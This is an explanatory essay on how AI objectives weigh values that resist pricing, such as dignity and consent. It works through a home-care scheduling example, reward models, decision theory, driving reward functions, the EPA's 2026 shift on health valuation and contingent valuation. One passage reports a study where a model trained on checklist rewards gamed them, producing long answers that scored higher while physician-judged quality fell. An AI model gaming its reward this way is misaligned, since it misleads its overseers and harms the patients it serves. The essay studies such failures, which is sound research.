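# Representing values that resist monetization in AI system objectives

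## What it means to give a value a price, a number or a rank

Monetization means stating what a good is worth in money. Governments do it when they weigh the cost of a safer road against the lives it would save, and courts do it when they award damages for an injury. Some goods are hard to value this way, and the usual examples are dignity, trust and close relationships. Someone who can readily say what they would pay for a cleaner may refuse to say how much money they would take to give up a friendship, or may name a figure and soon take it back.

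Many AI systems learn to act by increasing a single score. Such a system trades off every good it affects against every other, even if nobody has thought about how to weigh them, so a designer who wants it to respect dignity has to decide how dignity enters the score. Decades of debate about goods that are hard to price offer some guidance. Economists have surveyed people on what they would pay for things nobody sells, philosophers have asked whether some values lack any common measure, and decision analysts have found ways to weigh unlike goods without money.

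### Two plans for home care

In home care, paid carers visit older or disabled people to help them wash, dress, eat and take their medicine. An AI system that schedules these visits might have to choose between two plans for one client.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per day | 12 | 9 |
| Different carers per month | 8 | 3 |
| Intimate care given in private and with consent | 80% | 95% |

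The figures are invented. A count of tasks measures practical help fairly directly, but the other two rows are only partial proxies for relationships and dignity. Three carers who never learn the client's name score the same as three who have become friends, and care given with consent behind a closed door can still be rough or condescending.

### How a system maximises one number

A scalar objective gives every outcome one number, which the system tries to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives scores and shifts towards the actions that scored well, the scalar objective is called the reward function. Rewards are usually added up over time, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, express the worth of a whole course of action as this sum. They point out that the reward at each step depends only on the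 state of the world and the action at that moment, so it leaves out values that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of the state includes the relevant history. The home-care scheduler has this problem. A single visit doesn't show whether the carer is the client's third this month or the eighth, so continuity can affect the reward only if the system keeps a record of who came before.

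Each measured respect in which outcomes differ is an attribute. Combining several attributes into one number is scalarization, and the commonest method is a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the amount of one attribute and each w is its weight. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each daily task, takes away 0.5 for each different carer, and gives 0.1 for each percentage point of private, consensual care. Plan A then scores 12 − 4 + 8 = 16 and Plan B scores 9 − 1.5 + 9.5 = 17, so the system picks Plan B. If the designer lowers the penalty per carer to 0.2 and the plans stay the same, Plan A wins by 18.4 to 17.9.

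Developers commonly use weighted sums to train language models. For open-ended tasks, they now often have one model check another's answer against a list of written criteria, called a rubric, and turn the results into a reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging the scores for each criterion as the default, with weights where some criteria matter more than others.

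When scores are added, a surplus on one attribute makes up for a shortfall on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that this treats all values as "mutually compensatory", so that enough helpfulness can offset a severe breach of safety. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the effect in medical advice. The researchers trained a small language model on a weighted sum of checklist items. Its score on checklists of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with some 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text. A reminder to stay hydrated could add as much to the training score as a correct decision about urgency, and it was far easier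 to produce. The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit only when a whole group was met, and let certain failures cancel a group's credit. The physician score recovered to 36.8, still well below its level before training. A language model, not clinicians, did the marking, so the study is better evidence about which answers a weighted sum rewards than about harm to patients.

### Learning the number from comparisons

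Often nobody writes the weights down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people (or another AI system) pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model, a trained model that predicts the reward from such judgments. The standard version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley-Terry formula:

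P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two options. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among judges. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that judges will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the options people chose become more probable under the formula. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score of zero does not mean that an option is worthless.

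The formula can give the same result for three different situations. Suppose a hundred care managers compare the two home-care plans and fifty pick each. They might all think the plans are equally good, or half might firmly prefer Plan A and half firmly prefer Plan B. It's also possible that none of them could rank the plans and they picked one only because the form required an answer. From that comparison alone, the best-fitting gap is zero in every case.

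The forms often hide the difference. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and early eight-point scales with no midpoint for one. Developers then reduced the eight-point answers to a choice of winner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because people who supply preference data generally cannot answer that two options are incomparable. Adding a tie box would not fully answer this objection, since a tie records a definite judgment that two options are equally good.

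### When one number can stand for someone's preferences

A designer can attach numbers to anything, but numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet conditions that decision theory states exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with two, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite set of options, numbers can represent the preferences if and only if both conditions hold.

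That number conveys only order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent to scores of 1, 2 and 300. This is a defect when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first. A scheduler whose carers sometimes fall ill therefore needs scores with meaningful averages.

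John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that two more conditions, both about lotteries, supply such numbers. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked by preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility, at the same odds, into two options does not reverse their order. A person who meets all four conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The proof also suggests how to measure utility. If Cardiff is someone's favourite holiday, Amsterdam the least favourite, and Bangkok exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff). The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

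People dispute each of these conditions. Many reject continuity, saying that no chance of ten dollars could justify any risk of death; the usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Completeness matters more for goods such as dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They use the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options that a person neither ranks nor finds equal. They cite empirical work in which such gaps appear, and conclude that utility functions at best approximate what people prefer.

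How serious a problem incomplete preferences are depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, a person has a preference between any two options, because someone who has to choose does choose. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may not have made that judgment. Many decision theorists then require only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions on rational preference. This weaker requirement only partly supports using a scalar objective, because there are usually many consistent ways to fill the gaps and a scalar objective contains one of them. Any two real numbers are equal or one is larger, so the system will rank pairs of outcomes that the people it serves have never ranked.

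### A price, a unit and a ranking

People who talk of "putting a number on" a value conflate three demands. The first is a price in money. The second is a common unit of any kind, so that we can say how much better one thing is than another. The third and weakest is a ranking, which needs neither money nor amounts.

Donor lungs have no lawful price in the United States, but the transplant system uses a points score to rank the patients who need them. The United States Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) makes it an offence to acquire or transfer a human organ for valuable consideration for use in a transplant, with a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), lists the score's weights, which add up to 100 apart from rounding. Survival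 on the waiting list and survival after the transplant count for about 23.6 each. A candidate who joined the list before turning 18 can gain 18.9, and the efficiency of placing the organ is worth up to 15. Blood type, immune sensitivity, height and having once been a living donor count for about 4.7 each. The points put all these factors in a common unit, and policymakers can change the trade-offs between them without consulting any market. HRSA describes a revision that replaced two scales for travel and proximity with the single one for placement efficiency and cut the other weights in proportion.

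Things can be ranked without a common unit of measurement. Before irrational numbers were accepted, Greek mathematicians could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but they had no number for how much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the word "incommensurable" to this case. In the strict sense, incommensurable values have no common unit of measurement. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that values can still be compared without one. A donation to Oxfam can be morally better than a new car even if no unit, such as dollars or utility, measures both. She adds that every comparison holds in some respect. Plan B is better than Plan A with respect to privacy and worse with respect to practical help, and someone who asks which is better overall has to say what "overall"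 covers, perhaps how well the client's life goes.

Some writing about AI confuses the lack of a common unit with the lack of a ranking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) repeats the observation that completeness rules out the incomparability of virtues such as justice and mercy, then uses "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably. Chang uses the same two virtues to distinguish the ideas, arguing that they may share no unit even though justice does more than mercy to make a state secure and legitimate. Completeness therefore fails only if some pair of options cannot be ranked, and the lack of a common unit is not enough to show this.

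A weighted sum needs a common unit, which can be money or, as in the lung score, points. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction derives a unit from a person's rankings, provided that the person can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. This unit measures strength of preference, not an amount of dignity.

### Why a good may resist pricing

In the simplest case, a good has no market. Agencies sell hours of care, but they may not sell the assurance of seeing a familiar face separately, so it has no market price. Clients might still be willing to name one. A price can be estimated from surveys or from what people pay for things that come bundled with the good.

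Refusing to put a price on something is different from not understanding the question. A daughter asked how many pounds her mother's privacy in the bathroom is worth may understand the question and still decline to answer. Better wording will not help, and recording her answer as zero would imply the opposite of her view. She may still be willing to say whether a rise from 80% to 95% in private, consensual care matters more to her than three extra tasks a day. Decision analysts use this kind of question to set swing weights.

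Some goods change when they are given a price. If an agency pays carers a bonus for each friendly conversation, a client who finds out has reason to doubt the friendship, even if the conversations continue. More accurate measurement cannot solve this, because the payment has changed what is being measured. The agency can instead protect the conditions in which friendship grows, such as stable rotas and unhurried visits, without putting a price on friendship itself.

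Carers must respect a client's right to give or refuse consent to intimate care, even when ignoring it would speed up the schedule. If the system's objective is a weighted sum that gives consent any finite weight, a large enough gain in completed tasks outweighs a breach. A right therefore calls for a limit on what the system may do, whatever the score.

Finally, people cannot rank some goods against the alternatives at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better and the two do not seem equally good. Philosophers disagree about whether such options really have no ranking or whether the ranking is merely vague. If they have none, more data will not produce one, and the system needs some way to leave the choice open or refer it to a person.

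Several of these reasons can apply to one good. Privacy in the bathroom, for example, has no market, relatives refuse to price it, and the client has a right to it. A designer who sees only the missing market will keep refining a survey to estimate a price, which addresses neither the relatives' refusal nor the client's right. The opposite mistake is to treat every refusal to name a price as proof that no ranking exists, and so to ask families to make decisions they have already made.

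## The exchange rates implied by an objective

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between every pair of attributes in it, whether or not anyone chose that rate. Suppose the designer of the home-care scheduler gives 1 point for each daily task, subtracts 0.2 for each different carer in the month, and adds 0.05 for each percentage point of private, consensual care. Plan A scores 12 − 1.6 + 4 = 14.4 and Plan B scores 9 − 0.6 + 4.75 = 13.15, so the system picks Plan A. With these weights, one more task is worth 20 percentage points of private, consensual care, because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The system would let such care fall from 95% to 76% to fit in one extra task. A designer who checked only whether each weight looked sensible might be shocked by that trade.

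### Dividing one weight by another

In any weighted sum, one more unit of attribute i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ units of attribute j. The scheduler's weights make a task worth five changes of carer or 20 percentage points of private care, so one carer fewer is worth 20 ÷ 5 = 4 percentage points. An objective with ten attributes has 45 such rates, and the designer fixes all of them by choosing nine independent ones.

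Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the exchange rates unchanged, but rescaling one attribute without adjusting its weight changes them. Designers often convert each attribute to a scale from 0 to 1 and weight them equally. The endpoints of each scale then determine the rates, although equal weighting can look like a way to avoid judging the attributes' importance. If the task scale runs from 0 to 20 tasks a day and the care scale from 0% to 100%, equal weights make one task worth 5 percentage points of private care. If the designer starts the care scale at 50% instead, on the ground that no agency does worse, the rate halves to 2.5 points.

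A weighted sum also keeps each exchange rate constant, however much of each attribute there is. Under other objectives, the rate can vary between outcomes. The rate between two attributes at any outcome is the ratio of their slopes, where an attribute's slope is how fast the score rises as that attribute increases slightly.

### Finding outcomes with equal scores

When a reward function adds up several terms over thousands of time steps, the ratio of two weights is hard to judge. A designer can instead look for outcomes that the objective scores equally and ask whether people would also consider them equally good. Researchers have similarly used people's and machines' choices to estimate the exchange rates of language models, whose weights on different outcomes can't be read directly.

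Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. For each function, they tried to work out the total reward, G, of three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. They presumed that people would rank success first and the crash last.

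If an objective agrees with that ranking, some gamble between success and a crash has the same expected score as staying parked. With p as the probability of success, the equation is:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A probability is hard to compare with a driving record, so Knox and colleagues converted it to distance. At the point of indifference the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route:

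kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

In one example, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and success 10. Driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, with crashes occurring halfway on average, that comes to 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash. Driving therefore has a higher expected score than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 0.83 km between crashes.

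### What published driving rewards accepted

One reward function in the study, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for reaching the other side and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre route, a successful crossing in four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds, which gives scores of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Setting off and waiting therefore score equally on average when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83. Under this objective, setting off scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six, or about once every 110 metres.

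Nine of the ten functions allowed this kind of analysis. Seven gave a higher score to setting off and crashing halfway than to staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world standards of safety do not apply. Under the strictest of the nine, driving and staying parked scored equally at one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score no worse by driving than by staying parked.

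These figures imply that the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash. With everything else unchanged, the intersection function's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require the same distance per crash, which is hard to see from the weights.

Many of the wrong rankings result from rewarding progress. A reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point for each metre travelled, so a car that crashed after 500 metres had earned about 500 points, while a parked car had none. As Knox and colleagues read the function's damage scale, wrecking the car completely subtracted 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Leaving the lane altogether subtracted 2 points, equal to the reward for two metres.

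The comparison with human drivers is rough, because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, often 1 km, and the human figures include only collisions reported to the police. These errors are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference. More importantly, a bad exchange rate does not always produce bad driving. A crash usually ended the trip and forfeited the reward for the remaining distance, so even the CARLA function scored a safe arrival (1,003) well above a crash (501). The function therefore rewarded safe driving when the car was capable of it, but when the car was not, it scored driving higher than staying parked, which was the sensible choice.

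Low penalties also have a practical defence, because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this problem but suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car's driving improves, or starting with a car that already drives reasonably well.

There is little sign that anyone chose the rates deliberately. The designers of eight of the functions described their methods to Knox and colleagues, and all had adjusted the weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. The functions date from 2017 to 2020 and come from research papers, so they are poor evidence about cars now on the road.

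### Attributes left out

An attribute missing from the objective has a weight of zero, so the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the objective rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that a car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly if its reward measures progress but omits the passengers' comfort.

Leaving a good out of an objective does no harm when that good happens to rise with the ones the objective counts. A scheduler rewarded for cutting travel between visits may also leave carers less tired, even though its objective doesn't count fatigue. The omission causes harm when the goods compete. Suppose a client receives 120 minutes of care a day, each task takes eight minutes, and any time left over is for conversation. Twelve tasks leave 24 minutes for conversation, but if the objective counts only tasks, the system schedules 15 and leaves none.

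Adding conversation to the objective may not be enough. At 0.1 points a minute, the eight minutes a task takes would earn only 0.8 points as conversation, while the task earns 1 point, so the system again schedules 15 tasks. At 0.15 points a minute, the same eight minutes of conversation would earn 1.2 points, so the system schedules no tasks, and the client gets two hours of conversation but no breakfast. Because both exchange rates are constant, the highest-scoring plan is either all tasks or all conversation.

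A rate that changes with the amount can produce a sensible compromise. If each of the first 20 minutes of conversation is worth 0.25 points and each later minute 0.05, the system now schedules 12 tasks and stops, because a thirteenth would earn 1 point but lose 1.2 points' worth of conversation. One task is worth 20 minutes of conversation when conversation is plentiful and four minutes when it is scarce. Knox and colleagues found a related fault in rewarding a car for the share of its route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

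Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit something people value. In their model, people are better off with more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another. The system's objective rises with the attributes it counts and leaves at least one out. As the system keeps raising its score, it moves resources away from the omitted attributes until they reach their lowest possible level. If no amount of the counted attributes can make up for this loss, people end up very badly off. People in the model do better if they can revise the objective while the system is acting.

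The theorem gives no reason to expect the loss of an omitted good that shares no resources with the goods in the objective, and a system that stops early may leave some of the omitted good intact. Conversation in the home-care example meets the theorem's conditions because it takes time that could be spent on tasks.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

An objective that counts every attribute people care about can still cause harm if it trades them against one another at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with every such attribute and differ from people's values only in these exchange rates. Its theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. For any point on the frontier, some objective that counts every attribute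 makes that point the best. When the possible outcomes are bounded, the worst point on the frontier therefore shows how much damage wrong exchange rates can do.

They illustrate this with a restaurant run by an AI system that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and an objective can lead there even if it values both goods. The scheduler that valued conversation at 0.1 points a minute made the same kind of mistake.

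Cross and colleagues discuss the theorem's limits. It shows that a harmful objective exists, but does not establish how likely training is to produce one. It describes what happens as the system's power to optimise grows without limit. Such an objective can lead to the worst possible outcome only if the set of outcomes has an unusual shape, which they call "not terribly natural". The system always ends up on the frontier, so it wastes nothing. The theorem allows objectives of any increasing shape, but a weighted sum cannot single out every point on some frontiers, so the theorem overstates what wrong weights alone can do.

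Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a designer a reason to look for missing attributes that compete with the counted ones. Even when nothing is missing, Cross and colleagues' result is a reason to calculate how the objective scores the extreme outcomes on the frontier.

### When a regulator stops pricing health

Money is one way to make exchange rates explicit. Knox and colleagues suggest writing a driving reward in a currency, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $11.6 million in 2020. Such a figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) explain in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that if people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical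 life is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million.

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used these values to estimate the benefits of cleaner air. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for ozone and fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can cause heart attacks and early death. It made this change in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule on pollution from new gas turbines, many of them in power plants.

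In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) priced some effects but not others. It estimated that operators would save a net $33.8 million to $87.0 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. It gave changes in nitrogen oxide emissions in tons and described their health effects in words. Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone. The yearly estimates add up to between a cut of 765 tons and a rise of 220 tons, depending on how many high-efficiency turbines companies build. Pricing the health effects could therefore have made the rule look better or worse.

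EPA's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected in particular to multiplying tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, which hides differences between places. It also listed uncertainties about how pollution affects mortality, whether there is a safe level and how to value a death avoided. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

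Many critics replied that health would be given no weight without a dollar value. EPA denied this. Its press secretary said the agency still considered health benefits and had only stopped putting a dollar value on them, according to an NPR story republished by GBH. Vox's Umair Irfan reported that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin also said the agency still considered lives saved when setting limits.

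Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, argue that uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. EPA had done this for years, using confidence intervals and calculations under different assumptions, and scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. They also accuse the agency of applying its new standard to benefits but not to costs. The costs of a regulation are uncertain too, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply, yet EPA kept pricing them. In the turbine analysis, it did so even while saying it had probably overestimated some of them. Hubbell led the team that built EPA's software for estimating health benefits, so he is an expert on the method but is also defending his own work. The criticism about unequal treatment does not depend on his authority, because anyone can check it against EPA's analysis.

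The critics are right that leaving a value blank has the same effect on a total as estimating it at exactly zero, and zero may lie far outside the plausible range. For its 2024 standard on fine particles, EPA had estimated net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. Someone could doubt half of that figure and still think their doubt was a poor reason to leave the entry blank.

Health may still carry weight in the decision without a dollar value. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Clean Air Act mostly directs EPA to set limits without comparing costs with monetized health benefits. For new turbines, the agency must identify the best proven way to reduce emissions, taking its cost into account. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting national air-quality standards. The requirement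 to compare costs and benefits comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. Jeffrey Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, told NPR that the agency had previously left health benefits unpriced in some rules on hazardous air pollutants.

If a system maximises a weighted sum and its designer leaves dignity out because every weight seems falsely precise, dignity has a weight of zero unless another part of the system, such as a constraint, protects it. EPA officials can rely on a statute and on a paragraph about health printed beside the total, but such a system can use neither. Whether officials will consider what the sum omits is a political question, and critics expect the missing figure to make weaker rules easier to defend. Holmstead, who defends the agency's legal discretion, agrees that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis needs dollar values on both sides.

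The agency set no date for returning to dollar values. According to an internal email reported in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the agency would put the same language in the analyses for all new clean-air rules, including the planned repeal of greenhouse-gas limits for power plants. The turbine rule took effect in March, and EPA corrected technical and typographical errors in it in mid-2026. The agency repealed the power-plant limits in September. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to stop the repeal, according to its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (2026).

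Outside researchers have put their own dollar value on the health effects. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that the completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant repeal alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings EPA had estimated. EPA distrusts this kind of valuation, but the estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the savings to exceed the harm to health.

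## Contingent valuation and the dispute over it

Economists can use wages to help estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more. But no wage or purchase shows what the Alaskan coast is worth to someone in Ohio who will never see it. Contingent valuation is a survey method for such cases. Researchers describe a good that nobody sells and a way of paying for it, ask people whether they would pay, and infer a money value from the answers. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, reports thousands of these studies in more than 130 countries, on subjects including river pollution, vaccines and a baseball stadium. Economists have argued about the method for decades, mainly over whether people have money values for such goods before someone asks.

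### From votes to a dollar figure

In the first study of this kind, in 1963, the economist Robert Davis asked visitors to the Maine woods whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more. He raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed. According to *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016), researchers learned from later versions that this bidding pulled answers towards the first figure mentioned, and that people found it hard to name a figure of their own. By the 1990s most researchers had settled on a single yes-or-no vote at a stated cost.

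*Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) describes the usual order of a survey. The interviewer names the sponsor and the topic and asks what the respondent already knows. The interviewer then describes the present state of the good, what a proposed programme would change, how the government would carry it out and how households would pay. The respondent votes on the programme. Afterwards, the interviewer checks how well the respondent understood the scenario and asks about matters such as income.

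The payment is usually a tax or a utility bill, which every household would have to pay if the programme went ahead. Researchers assign the costs at random, so one person votes on $20 and another on $100. Respondents also need to believe that officials might act on the result. Carson and a co-author showed that under these conditions nobody gains by voting against a programme they value above its cost, or for one they value below it. The proof assumes that the vote has no effect on what the government offers later.

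The researchers then fit a curve to the share of people who vote yes at each cost, t:

Pr(yes at t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bt)))

Here a reflects how attractive the programme is when it costs nothing, and b reflects how quickly support falls as the cost t rises. The formula predicts an even split when a − bt = 0, so the median willingness to pay is a/b.

Suppose a county considers restoring a marsh and paying for it with a one-off tax. Half the respondents vote on a cost of $20 and half on $100. At $20, 73% vote yes, and at $100, 27% do. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes vote equals a − bt. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1 and that of 27/73 is about −1, which gives two equations:

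a − 20b = 1
a − 100b = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 80b = 2, so b = 0.025 and a = 1.5. The median is 1.5 ÷ 0.025 = $60, the tax that would split the county evenly.

A cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because the total value is the mean multiplied by the number of households. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so its mean is also $60. But the curve implies that 18% of people would vote no even if the restoration were free, as though they would pay to stop it. An analyst who assumes that nobody values the marsh at less than zero gets a mean of ln(1 + e^a)/b, or about $68. For 100,000 households, the same votes then give a total of $6.8 million instead of $6.0 million.

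This is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, where a is the programme's score and bt is the score for keeping the money. Because one option is a known sum, the scores convert into dollars.

### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

When an oil spill kills fish, market prices give a fair idea of what fishermen have lost, and tourists' spending and travel give a rougher idea of what visitors have lost. Passive-use value is what a thing is worth to people who never use it, such as someone who wants a wilderness to exist but has no plans to go there. It hardly shows in people's behaviour, so economists who want to measure it have to ask people about it. The same is true in home care, where people who will never need a carer may still want others to be washed in private, though nothing they buy would show it.

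In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled at least 11 million gallons of oil off a part of Alaska that few people visited. The state hired Carson and colleagues to survey the American public about paying to prevent a similar spill. Their questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 24 pages of maps, photographs, show cards and figures. They estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion, or roughly $30 per household. A separate study put the value of lost recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million, so nearly all of the measured loss fell on people who would never have gone there.

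Exxon's settlement of about $3 billion matched the survey's estimate but does not confirm it. According to Carson, Exxon spent about $2 billion of that on responding to the spill and restoring the area, and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of the prevention plan described in the survey, which included tugs to escort tankers. By 2010, those tugs had taken control of tankers in trouble four times.

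Exxon also paid for research into the method's flaws, and the researchers presented their work at a conference in 1992. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman, William Desvousges and Daniel Kahneman among those who testified against the method on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson led the economic side of the government's damage assessment for the spill. Because there were interests on both sides, the experiments are a better guide to the method than anyone's overall verdict.

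They testified before a panel convened by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1989 that damages could include passive-use losses if someone could measure them reliably. The Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel. The other members were the economists Paul Portney, Edward Leamer and Roy Radner and the survey researcher Howard Schuman.

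Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that good studies could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". They set demanding standards for these studies. Researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, and ask how they would vote on a proposal that would cost them a given amount. They should remind respondents of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money. When unsure which method to use, researchers should choose the one that gives the lower value.

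The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call a result unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents misunderstood the task or did not believe the area would recover, or if they explained their votes without mentioning the programme's cost or value. It would also call a result unreliable if the answers varied too little with the size of the damage. Carson says the panel's recommendations largely followed the Exxon Valdez study but added this last test.

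The report did not end the dispute. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless" and named three problems that had persisted for two decades: people say they would pay more than they actually do, they ask far more to give up a good than they would pay to gain it, and their answers barely change with the amount of the good offered. In the same journal issue, Carson argued that research had answered these criticisms or had shown the same behaviour in ordinary markets.

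### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in a mall what they would pay for nets to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000, and a third 200,000. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) gives the average answers as $80, $78 and $88. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds values each bird at 4 cents, while one that would pay $88 to save 200,000 values each at less than a twentieth of a cent. The same study could therefore produce two exchange rates between birds and dollars that differ by a factor of about 90.

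Defenders point out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and Carson argues that a professional ecologist might have seen little difference between them. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with losses of 1% and 10%, the two groups gave clearly different answers. The percentages explain part of the original result, since someone who cares about the population more than about each bird has reason to give similar answers. But 2% is still more than twice "much less than 1%", and the average payment rose by only a tenth. The panel knew about the percentages and still thought the study raised serious questions.

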